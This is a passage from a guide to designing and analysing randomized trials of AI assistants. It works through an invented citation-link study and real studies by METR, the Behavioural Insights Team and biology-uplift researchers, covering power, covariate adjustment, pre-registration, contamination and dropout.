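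A company that wants to know how much the links help, not just whether they do, should choose its sample size by the width of the confidence interval. An interval of $\pm E$ standard deviations requires $2 \times 1.96^2 / E^2$ people per group. Estimating the gain to within half a question ($E$ = 0.25) would take 123 people per group, about twice as many as detecting a gain of one question.

### Adjusting for screening scores

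Some of the variation in scores comes from differences in ability that the company has already measured with its screening test. It can remove this part with a regression called analysis of covariance. The regression predicts each person's main score from their screening score and estimates how much better people with links do than people without links who had the same screening score:

$$y_i = a + \tau T_i + \beta(x_i - \bar{x}) + e_i$$

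For person $i$, $y_i$ is the main score and $x_i$ is the screening score. The average screening score is $\bar{x}$, and $T_i$ is 1 with links and 0 without. The company wants to know $\tau$, the effect of the links. The slope $\beta$ is the number of extra questions predicted by one more screening point, $a$ is the expected main score without links for a reader with the average screening score, and $e_i$ is the part of the person's main score that the other terms don't account for.

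The estimated effect is the difference in main scores minus the part that the difference in screening scores predicts. Suppose the group with links scored 0.2 points higher on the screening test, and each extra screening point predicts a main score 0.6 questions higher. The estimated gain then falls from 1.0 to 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 questions.

The greater benefit is precision. If screening and main scores correlate at $\rho$, the variance of $e_i$ is $(1 - \rho^2)$ times the variance of the main scores. A correlation of 0.6 removes 0.6² = 36% of the variance and lowers the standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6. The interval around the effect shrinks from ±1.16 to ±0.93 questions. The sample size formula becomes $15.7(1 - \rho^2)/d^2$.

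| Correlation | People needed per group for d = 0.5 | Smallest detectable d with 24 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 57 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.65 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the company's power to detect a gain of one question rises from 40% to about 55% at no extra cost, which is still well short of 80%.

Schwarz (2025), in *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, illustrates the effect with made-up data from two groups of five. Adjustment barely changes the difference between the groups, from 11 points to 11.48, but it removes much of the noise, so the p-value falls from 0.109 to 0.011. The correlation in this example is 0.86, far higher than a short screening test is likely to produce.

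Even a correlation of 0.6 is optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* found that patients' ratings before and after treatment mostly correlated at 0.4 to 0.6, and recommends assuming a conservative value. The company's screening test and main test have different questions, so it would be wiser to plan for 0.3 or 0.4. If the screening score turns out to be unrelated to the outcome, adjusting for it reduces precision very little, as Schwarz shows, unless the groups are tiny.

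The company must not adjust for anything the links could change, such as how often a reader checked the report. If the links help by getting people to check more claims, comparing people who checked equally often would hide that benefit.

### Why 288 answers are not 288 people

The 24 people in each group answer 12 questions apiece. The 288 answers aren't independent, because a good reader tends to get most questions right. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication, which *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) describes as one of the biggest threats to valid conclusions.

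If a person's answers to any two questions correlate at $r$, their $m$ answers contain as much information as $m / (1 + (m-1)r)$ independent ones. The correlation of 0.4 between two halves of the test, assumed earlier, corresponds to 0.1 between single questions. The 288 answers therefore contain as much information as 288 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) = 137 independent ones. Treating all 288 as independent would give an interval of about ±0.8 questions instead of ±1.16, and a gain of one question would wrongly appear significant.

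The same issue affected the database study, which recorded 238 task times from 20 people. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.044 for the difference in time. When Ipeirotis and Zheng based the test on the number of people instead, the p-value rose to 0.059.

The simplest solution is to give each person a single score, as in the regression above. A mixed model keeps the separate answers but accounts for who gave each one and which question it answered:

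$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = a + \tau T_i + \beta x_i + u_i + w_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, and modeling the log odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1. $T_i$ and $x_i$ mean the same as before, but $\tau$ and $\beta$ now measure changes in the log odds. $u_i$ is how much better or worse person $i$ does than their screening score predicts, and $w_j$ is how easy question $j$ is. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves and estimates the widths of those curves. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the purpose of the random draws with research on logical reasoning, where researchers want to draw conclusions about a whole class of problems and not only the ones they used.

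Both groups answer the same questions, so an easy question doesn't favor either version. But the links may help more with some questions than with others, so a different set of 12 might give a different result. The model needs another term, $v_j T_i$, to allow for this. If the links raise the chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, the interval for the effect on customers' questions in general grows from ±1.16 to about ±1.5 questions. Even with unlimited participants, it would be about ±1.0, and only more questions could narrow it further. Studies of brain activity have the same problem, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that analyses that ignore it produce too many false positives.

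*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) notes that most power formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and questions. Researchers can instead estimate power by simulating the study 1,000 times with an assumed effect, running the planned analysis on each simulated dataset, and counting how often the result is significant. The paper recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. That number doesn't transfer directly to a reading test, but 12 questions is a small set by comparison. The company therefore uses one score per person for its main analysis and limits its conclusion to these 12 questions.

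### Choosing one main outcome

The company measures multiple-choice scores, open-ended scores, time, workload and satisfaction. If the links have no effect on any of these five outcomes, and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. If the company picked the best result afterwards, it would therefore often report an effect that doesn't exist.

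The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome in advance. The company chooses the number of correct multiple-choice answers, because 12 questions measure a reader more reliably than two open-ended tasks. It will report the other outcomes as secondary results that need confirmation.

If two outcomes matter equally, the company can require a p-value below 0.025 for each, which raises the sample size for an effect of 0.5 from 63 to 77 per group. The Holm method, which Maier and colleagues used in their study of idea generation, is less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next smallest with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first is significant, because it is below 0.017. The second is above 0.025, so the method stops there and the third isn't significant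 either, even though it is below 0.05.

Comparisons can multiply quickly, even in a small study. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) measured brain activity while 54 people, 18 per group, wrote essays with an LLM, with a search engine or without help. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, which compare several groups or sessions at once, without clearly explaining how it corrected for the number of tests. If there were no real effects, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 significant results at the 5% threshold. Some conclusions about essay topics also relied on only two to four essays per group. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 people, though they aimed for 95% power, which is more demanding than the usual 80%.

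Comparing subgroups takes even more people. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether the links help weak readers more than strong ones would take about four times as many participants as testing the main effect, or roughly 250 per group for an effect of 0.5.

### Writing the rules before seeing the data

Researchers also have to decide whose data to leave out. In the database study, the LLM tool timed out on 11 of 12 tasks for one participant. Ipeirotis and Zheng kept this person in the main analysis because anyone who uses the tool is exposed to its failures. With that participant included, the tool's users answered 46% of the tasks correctly, compared with 64% for people who wrote SQL by hand (p = 0.08). Without that participant, the figures were 50% and 64% (p = 0.14). There are good arguments for either choice, so researchers should make it before they know how it affects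 the result.

An exclusion rule can also bias the comparison. If the company dropped everyone who finished in under ten minutes, it might remove careless readers from one group and, from the other, readers who finished quickly because the links helped them. It is safer to exclude people for reasons unrelated to the version they used, such as a power cut. The company should also explain each exclusion and report the results with and without the excluded people. Stanković and colleagues note that 55 people completed the essay study but the analysis included only 54, with no clear reason given.

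Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan, for example on the website of the Open Science Framework, before collecting data. The company's plan could say:

1. The hypothesis is that readers with links will answer more questions correctly than readers without links.
2. The primary outcome is the number of correct answers out of 12.
3. The analysis is a regression on version and screening score, with a two-sided test.
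4. The sample is 48 people, and nobody will compare the groups before the last session.
5. A participant's data will be left out only if a fault unrelated to the version stopped the session.
6. All other outcomes and subgroup comparisons are exploratory.

The fourth point prevents the company from ending the study as soon as the result looks good. Testing once after 24 people and again after 48 would raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

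The company should also state in the plan what it will do with each possible result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly ask AI developers that test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

Researchers can depart from a registered plan if they say so and explain why. It also helps to write the scoring and analysis code in advance and test it on pilot data. The first version of the database paper relied partly on hand-recorded values. When Ipeirotis and Zheng rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, the accuracy comparison reversed and favored writing SQL by hand.

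### Stricter tests or closer observation

Researchers disagree about what standard of evidence AI studies should meet. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, because the field is young, researchers can analyze the same data in many ways, and early false positives could influence later research and decisions about releasing AI systems. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also advises treating p-values as degrees of evidence rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

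With this threshold, 2.81 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and detecting an effect of 0.5 at 80% power takes 107 people per group instead of 63. To see the benefit of the extra people, suppose companies test 100 features, of which 20 have an effect of 0.5 and 80 have none.

| People per group | Threshold | Useful features found | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
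| 24 | 0.05 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 63 | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 24 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 107 | 0.005 | 16 | 0.4 | 2% |

The stricter significance threshold nearly eliminates false positives when a study has enough people, but in a small study it mostly causes researchers to miss useful features. Using it also means treating a false positive as much worse than a missed effect. Naqvi and colleagues explain that even the usual combination of 0.05 and 80% power treats false positives as about four times as serious. In research on misuse, missing that a model helps people do something dangerous may be the worse mistake.

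Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, take almost the opposite position, which they call "description over power." They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished the three-day procedure, compared with one of the other five. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

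With five people per group, a result of three successes against one has a p-value of about 0.5. Even five against none would give 0.008, so no possible outcome could have met the stricter threshold.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is hard to measure. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each step and how the AI contributes to them. In an early trial, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a test of average success would not have revealed.

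The observations are valuable, but the argument against testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and random assignment prevents those differences from systematically favoring one group. Watching someone succeed with an AI system doesn't show that they would have failed without it. Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, also require a yes-or-no answer. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that, other things being equal, a larger study is better.

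A study of 12 to 24 people is good at finding problems. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of $n$ people runs into it is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 72% for 12 people and 92% for 24. A study this small is much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. If none of 24 people run into a problem, it could still affect up to about 12% of users. Small studies can also give a rough idea of how much scores vary and show how people go about a task, as the spreadsheet study by Liu and colleagues did with 24 participants. Naqvi and colleagues report that when interviewees are similar to one another, new themes usually stop appearing after 9 to 17 interviews.

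Studies this small can reliably detect only very large differences between groups. Two groups of 12 have 80% power to detect an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, and two groups of six, about 1.8. An effect that large is possible if people can't do the task at all without the assistant, but unlikely for a feature such as links. A non-significant result from so few people is not evidence that a feature doesn't work.

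The company isn't making a general claim about AI, so it keeps the threshold of 0.05. To have 80% power for a gain of one question, it would still need about 80 people in total if screening scores correlate at 0.6 with the outcome, and more if the correlation is lower. It has the budget for only 48, so it registers the study as an estimate of the gain and states in the plan that the study can reliably detect only gains of about 1.3 questions or more. It also records the sessions to see how people use the links.

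## Running the sessions

The invented company now has two versions of its assistant, two groups of 24 people, a set of tasks and a registered plan. During the sessions, it has to treat both groups alike except for the links. It also has to stop participants from using other AI tools or quitting halfway, or at least find out how often they do.

### The order of a session

Each participant comes alone for about 100 minutes.

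| Step | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5 | The participant reads what the session involves and agrees or leaves |
| Training | 10 | A video shows how to question the assistant and how to find a passage in the report |
| Practice task | 5 | The participant answers a question about a different report, then says how well they expect to do |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33 | 12 questions, then the workload questionnaire |
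| Open-ended tasks | 33 | Two tasks, then the workload questionnaire again |
| Final questionnaire | 9 | Questions about the assistant, other AI tools, age and gender |
| Debriefing | 5 | The company explains what it was testing and answers questions |

Participants also have to consent before the earlier screening test, since the company collects data there. The consent form tells them that they will use one of several versions of an AI assistant and lists what the company records. They learn only in the debriefing that the study is about links.

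Questions about age and gender come last because they could remind people of stereotypes about who is good at a task. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked these questions after the tasks for this reason.

A supervisor who knows which version someone has may give that person more encouragement. The company therefore has the supervisor read from a script, and the software loads the right version without showing the supervisor which one it is.

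### Training, logs and a full rehearsal

If one group gets better training, the study partly measures the training. Showing everyone a video doesn't guarantee that they can use the tool. In the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues taught developers to use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and checked that they could get it to edit files, accept its changes and return to an earlier version. The company can do something similar by having every participant find the passage behind one of the assistant's claims, with one group clicking a link and the other searching the report.

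People may ignore a feature they know how to use. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with LLMs and others with only the internet. Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped the AI diagnose failed experiments. In the programming experiment, the recordings the researchers labeled showed no AI use in 16.4% of the cases where AI was allowed.

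The company logs how many links each answer contained, which ones the reader clicked and how long each passage stayed open. For readers without links, it logs their searches in the report. If the two groups score the same and hardly anyone clicked, the company has learned that readers ignore the links, but not whether the links would help people who use them.

Before the first real session, six people who won't be in the study go through the whole procedure, three with each version. The company checks that they understand the instructions, that the software keeps working through 100 minutes of use, and that the planned analysis runs on the resulting logs. If nobody in the rehearsal clicks a link, the company can still improve the training or make the links easier to see. If it made such a change after the study began, early and late participants would have used different products.

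This work takes more time than researchers tend to expect. The biology trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, and METR's account describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. The company's 48 sessions alone will take 80 hours of supervision.

### What participants expect from AI

People who believe that a tool will help them may try harder, give it better ratings or check its answers less. Drug trials deal with these expectancy effects by giving the control group a pill that looks the same. Participants who chat with an AI will almost certainly notice it, so the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues say that hiding it from them is often infeasible. They suggest at least hiding which condition each participant was in from the people who score or analyze the results.

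Von Felten and colleagues studied the effect of expectations alone, using an AI that didn't exist. Twenty-eight students used the same ordinary computer mouse under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the researchers described it as a normal mouse. In another, they said that "predictive AI" was correcting the cursor's path. In the third, participants rested one hand on a sensor that supposedly let an AI adjust the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the AI connection look real, and asked people to take off their watches to avoid "measurement errors."

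Each participant made 675 clicks, alternating between two targets. According to Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, the time per click rises with the difficulty $\log_2(2D/W)$, where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ is its width. A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds achieves 5 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy.

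| | Normal mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with sensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about two points on the seven-point scale, but performance barely changed. A large undetected effect on performance is unlikely, because even if a person's results with two of the settings correlated at only 0.5, the 95% interval around a difference would be about ±0.27 bits per second, or 5%. The workload ratings didn't differ significantly either. The sensor scored lower on usability, although the difference was significant in one test and not in another that suited the data better. But in interviews, participants described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster,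 and nobody suspected a trick.

Earlier studies disagree about whether believing that an AI is helping improves performance. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people reacted faster when they wrongly believed that an AI was supporting them. In another experiment, people with a sham AI rated their own performance higher, both before and after the task, but did no better. In a third, just mentioning AI made a computer game more immersive. Beliefs also have little effect on how well people can click on targets. A reader who trusts an assistant may stop checking its claims, which could change a test score more than beliefs about a mouse would change clicking performance.

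The ablated baseline avoids most of this. All 48 participants know that they are using an AI assistant, they all read the same description of it, and nobody needs to know that there are two versions, one with links and one without. Participants may trust the assistant more because they see links, but that is an effect of the links and belongs in the result. The question about expectations after the practice task shows whether the groups expect different things from the assistant. In the final questionnaire, the company can ask participants what they think the study was testing.

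Researchers who compare an AI assistant with a no-AI control have to decide whether to remove the effect of participants' expectations. They should remove it if they want to know what the model itself contributes. They may want to keep it if they want to know what will happen when an employer introduces an AI tool, because employees will have expectations about that tool too.

### Keeping other AI tools out

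Almost anyone in the control group can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose that in the company's no-AI comparison described earlier, people score 5.5 with only the report and 8.0 with the assistant. If 6 of the 24 people in the control group secretly use a chatbot that helps them just as much, their group's mean rises to 5.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.1, and the measured gain falls from 2.5 to 1.9 questions.

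Contamination can also affect a comparison of two assistants. A reader who gets frustrated without links might upload the report to a general chatbot, which works as well as the full version in the invented example.

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several precautions:

- Monitor what participants do, for example with screen recordings.
- Give them laptops with restricted software, or block AI sites on the network.
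- Design payments so that people have a reason to follow the rules.
- Afterwards, offer an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to using other AI without a penalty.
- Separate the groups by schedule or location, so that people can't share answers or methods.

Participants can still reach blocked sites on their phones, so the company has them leave their phones outside. Researchers also have to decide whether to allow search engines, many of which now answer questions with AI. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in the condition without AI.

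A bonus for correct answers makes people try harder, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. The company pays a fixed amount and confirms the payment before it asks about other AI tools, so that participants know an honest answer won't affect their pay. Some who used such tools will still deny it, so the company also needs recordings. In the programming experiment, the researchers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings, too little to change the result much.

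Removing the people who cheated, as some interviewees recommended, can bias the result because cheaters may differ from everyone else. Suppose the six people in the control group who used a chatbot are weak readers who would have scored 4.0 without it, while the other 18 average 6.0. Removing the six leaves a control mean of 6.0 and a measured gain of 2.0 questions. Keeping them gives a gain of 1.9, so removing them barely improves the estimate, which is still well below the true gain of 2.5.

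### Analyzing everyone as assigned

The same problem arises when participants don't use what the researchers gave them. Suppose 6 of the 24 people given links never click one. The table shows how people who click links and people who don't would score with and without them. A real study couldn't fill in the second row, because researchers can't tell which of the people without links would have clicked one.

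| | 18 who click when they can | 6 who never click | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With links | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Without links | 7.17 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If the company drops the six people who never clicked, it compares 8.5 with 7.0 and finds a gain of 1.5 questions. If it moves them to the group without links, that group's mean falls to (24 × 7.0 + 6 × 6.5) / 30 = 6.9, and the gain grows to 1.6. Both numbers are too high because the company has removed weak readers from only one group.

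If we count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, the gain is 8.0 − 7.0 = 1.0. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It preserves the balance that randomization created, and it measures what the company wants to know, because some customers won't click on links either.

The company can still estimate how much the links help people who use them. Since 75% of the group clicked, the average gain among those who clicked is 1.0 / 0.75 = 1.33 questions, which matches the first column (8.5 − 7.17). This calculation is valid only if the links make no difference to people who never click. It would be wrong if, for example, just seeing the links made some readers trust wrong answers.

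Becker and colleagues followed the same principle in their programming experiment. They compared tasks where they allowed AI with tasks where they didn't, even if the developer chose not to use it when it was allowed.

### When one group loses more people

Researchers can't include a participant in the analysis of their assigned group if that person left before finishing. This matters little if similar people leave each group at the same rate, but it matters a great deal if the AI causes people to leave.

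In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioral science to policy, asked adults in the United Kingdom and the United States to make a series of short decisions online. Some participants had a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Group | Started | Finished attentively | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 1,301 | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
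| LLM available on request | 1,285 | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| At least one message to the LLM required | 1,301 | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Same, but the LLM encouraged reflection and gave no answers | 1,221 | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

The LLM took up to ten seconds to reply, people in the last two groups couldn't answer a question until they had sent it a message, and many gave up.

In one task, participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. On one route 11% of drivers arrived late, and on the other 15% did. Participants read that they had taken the better route and that their passenger had either caught the flight or missed it. Without an LLM, participants were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger had missed the flight than if the passenger had caught it. In the group that had to consult the LLM, the difference was 10 points.

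The LLM may have helped people see that one unlucky trip is weak evidence about a route. But if impatient people tend both to quit slow surveys and to decide on impulse, those who stayed would have looked more rational even if the LLM had given useless advice. BIT found that the remaining participants in the four groups were similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics. However, people who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income than people who left. They may also have differed in patience, which BIT didn't measure.

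BIT therefore used a method called Lee bounds to calculate how large the distortion could be. The method removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of participants. It does this twice, removing the highest scorers the first time and the lowest scorers the second. BIT's groups kept 94% and 70% of their participants, so each calculation removes (94 − 70) / 94, or about a quarter, of the people who finished without an LLM.

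Suppose the company lost people at these rates, with more dropout in the group with links, and found a mean of 8.0 in that group and 7.0 in the baseline group. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.0, removing the best quarter of the baseline group lowers its mean to 6.15, and removing the worst quarter raises it to 7.85. The true gain among people who would finish with either version could then be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.85 questions, before allowing for chance. The method assumes that the links don't cause anyone to finish who would otherwise have dropped out.

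Some of BIT's results, including the one about the taxi, could shrink substantially or even reverse under the worst assumptions. These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, so the LLM may well have had the effect that BIT measured, but the experiment can't confirm this.

It is much better to prevent uneven dropout. BIT could have given people without an LLM an equally long task, such as writing down their reasons, although that might also have changed their decisions. The company can prevent it more easily because both versions are equally slow and both groups do the same work. If someone wants to leave early, the supervisor can ask them to answer the remaining questions quickly, since a rushed score is more useful than none. People who don't turn up at all cause no bias, as long as they don't know which version they would have used.

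### METR's first developer study

For their programming experiment, Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as errors to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. If so, they could choose any tool, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. It was important that developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, because with AI they might write longer code or split one job into several, which would raise a count of lines or finished tasks without any real gain.

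The study measured

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval around the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The raw averages differ by 34%, which is more than the measured slowdown, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take.

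Those forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so developers could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and hours of experience with it barely changed their minds. Their optimism also makes it hard to blame the slowdown on expectancy effects, which should have favored AI.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, which may explain where the extra time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the experiment had led them to use AI more than they normally would, but AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others.

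The main weakness is that the developers reported their own working times, although other measures gave similar results. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. AI might have helped much more in small or unfamiliar projects. The tools date from the first half of 2025, so the 19% figure has little bearing on tools from late 2026. The gap between what people believed and what happened is the more lasting lesson, because it shows that questionnaire answers can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

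### The second study and its missing tasks

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with better tools and more people. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the result in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

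The random assignment was as fair as before, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for this reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

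In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, three take one hour each and the other seven take 3.6 hours each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28.2, or by about 30%. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the measured reduction is only 10%. That figure is correct for the seven submitted tasks but not for the developer's work as a whole.

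The first study may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Other problems arose after the coin flip, so they can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who used AI agents also found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

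METR thinks that the missing people and tasks probably make its estimate too low, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more. An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI. The withheld tasks were probably even more favorable to AI, but nobody recorded how long they took, so no reanalysis can include them.

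### Other ways to measure the benefit

METR considered six changes or alternatives, each with its own drawback.

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Less like ordinary work |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | The task isn't the developer's own |
| One condition per developer for all tasks | Less reason to select tasks | More people refuse to take part, and estimates are less precise |
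| Records of everyday AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No random comparison |
| Questionnaires | Quick and cheap | People misjudge the effect of AI |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No participants needed | No measurement of how people work with AI |

METR has published results from several of these approaches, and the results differ widely. METR (2026) used records of seven technical employees' work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate how much time it had saved them in January 2026. The estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats them as a rough upper limit, because finishing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean producing ten times as much value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR also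 doubts these numbers, and the first study gives good reason to.

The most recent result comes from a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

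This design avoids the two biggest problems of the second study, because participants can't choose their tasks and nobody has to work without AI. The company's comparison of two assistants has the same advantages. But the pilot measures only the benefit of a newer model over an older one. It also covers only one task, with an easily measured goal, so the factor of 1.8 may not apply to research in general.

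## Interpreting and reporting the result

After the last session, the invented company subtracts one group's mean score from the other's and calculates an interval around the difference. It decided in advance that the links are worth their cost only if they add at least one correct answer in 12, so it should compare the interval with both zero and one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting such a threshold of practical importance before the analysis, because afterwards it is tempting to call any result important.

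### Three possible results

The table shows three invented results, each with 24 people per version and a standard deviation of 2.0.

| Gain with links | 95% interval | p-value | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 questions | 1.1 to 3.5 | under 0.001 | The links help enough to justify their cost |
| −0.4 questions | −1.6 to 0.8 | 0.49 | The links don't help enough to justify their cost |
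| 1.0 question | −0.2 to 2.2 | 0.09 | The links may or may not be worth keeping |

The first result is a clear benefit because even the lower end of the interval is above one question. A gain of 1.4 would also be statistically significant, but its interval would run from 0.2 to 2.6. The company would then know that the links help, but not whether they help enough to be worth paying for.

Neither of the other two results is significant, but they differ in an important way. The second rules out a useful gain, while in the third, which comes from the group means of 8.0 and 7.0 used in earlier examples, the best estimate is the hoped-for gain. It would therefore be careless to summarize both as "no effect". Readers can't see this difference from the p-values alone, because a large p-value can come from a tiny effect measured precisely or a large effect measured imprecisely.

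A study of 48 people will often fail to rule out a useful gain even when there is none. To rule one out, the upper end of the interval must fall below one question, which happens only if the group with links scores at least 0.16 questions lower than the other group. If the links made no difference, the study would rule out a useful gain only about four times in ten.

To show that two versions are practically equal, the company needs an equivalence test, which *Principles and Guidelines* suggests considering when researchers expect little or no effect. The company chooses a margin, here one question in either direction, and tests separately whether it can reject a gain and a loss of that size. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. With 48 people, that interval extends 0.97 either side of the observed difference, so the observed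 difference would have to be almost zero. With about 140 people, the company would have an 80% chance of passing both tests if the versions were equally good.

### The Active Site trial

The eight-week biology trial mentioned earlier shows how hard a null result can be to interpret. Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly assigned 77 novices to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks with almost no guidance. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

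Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = 0.79,$$

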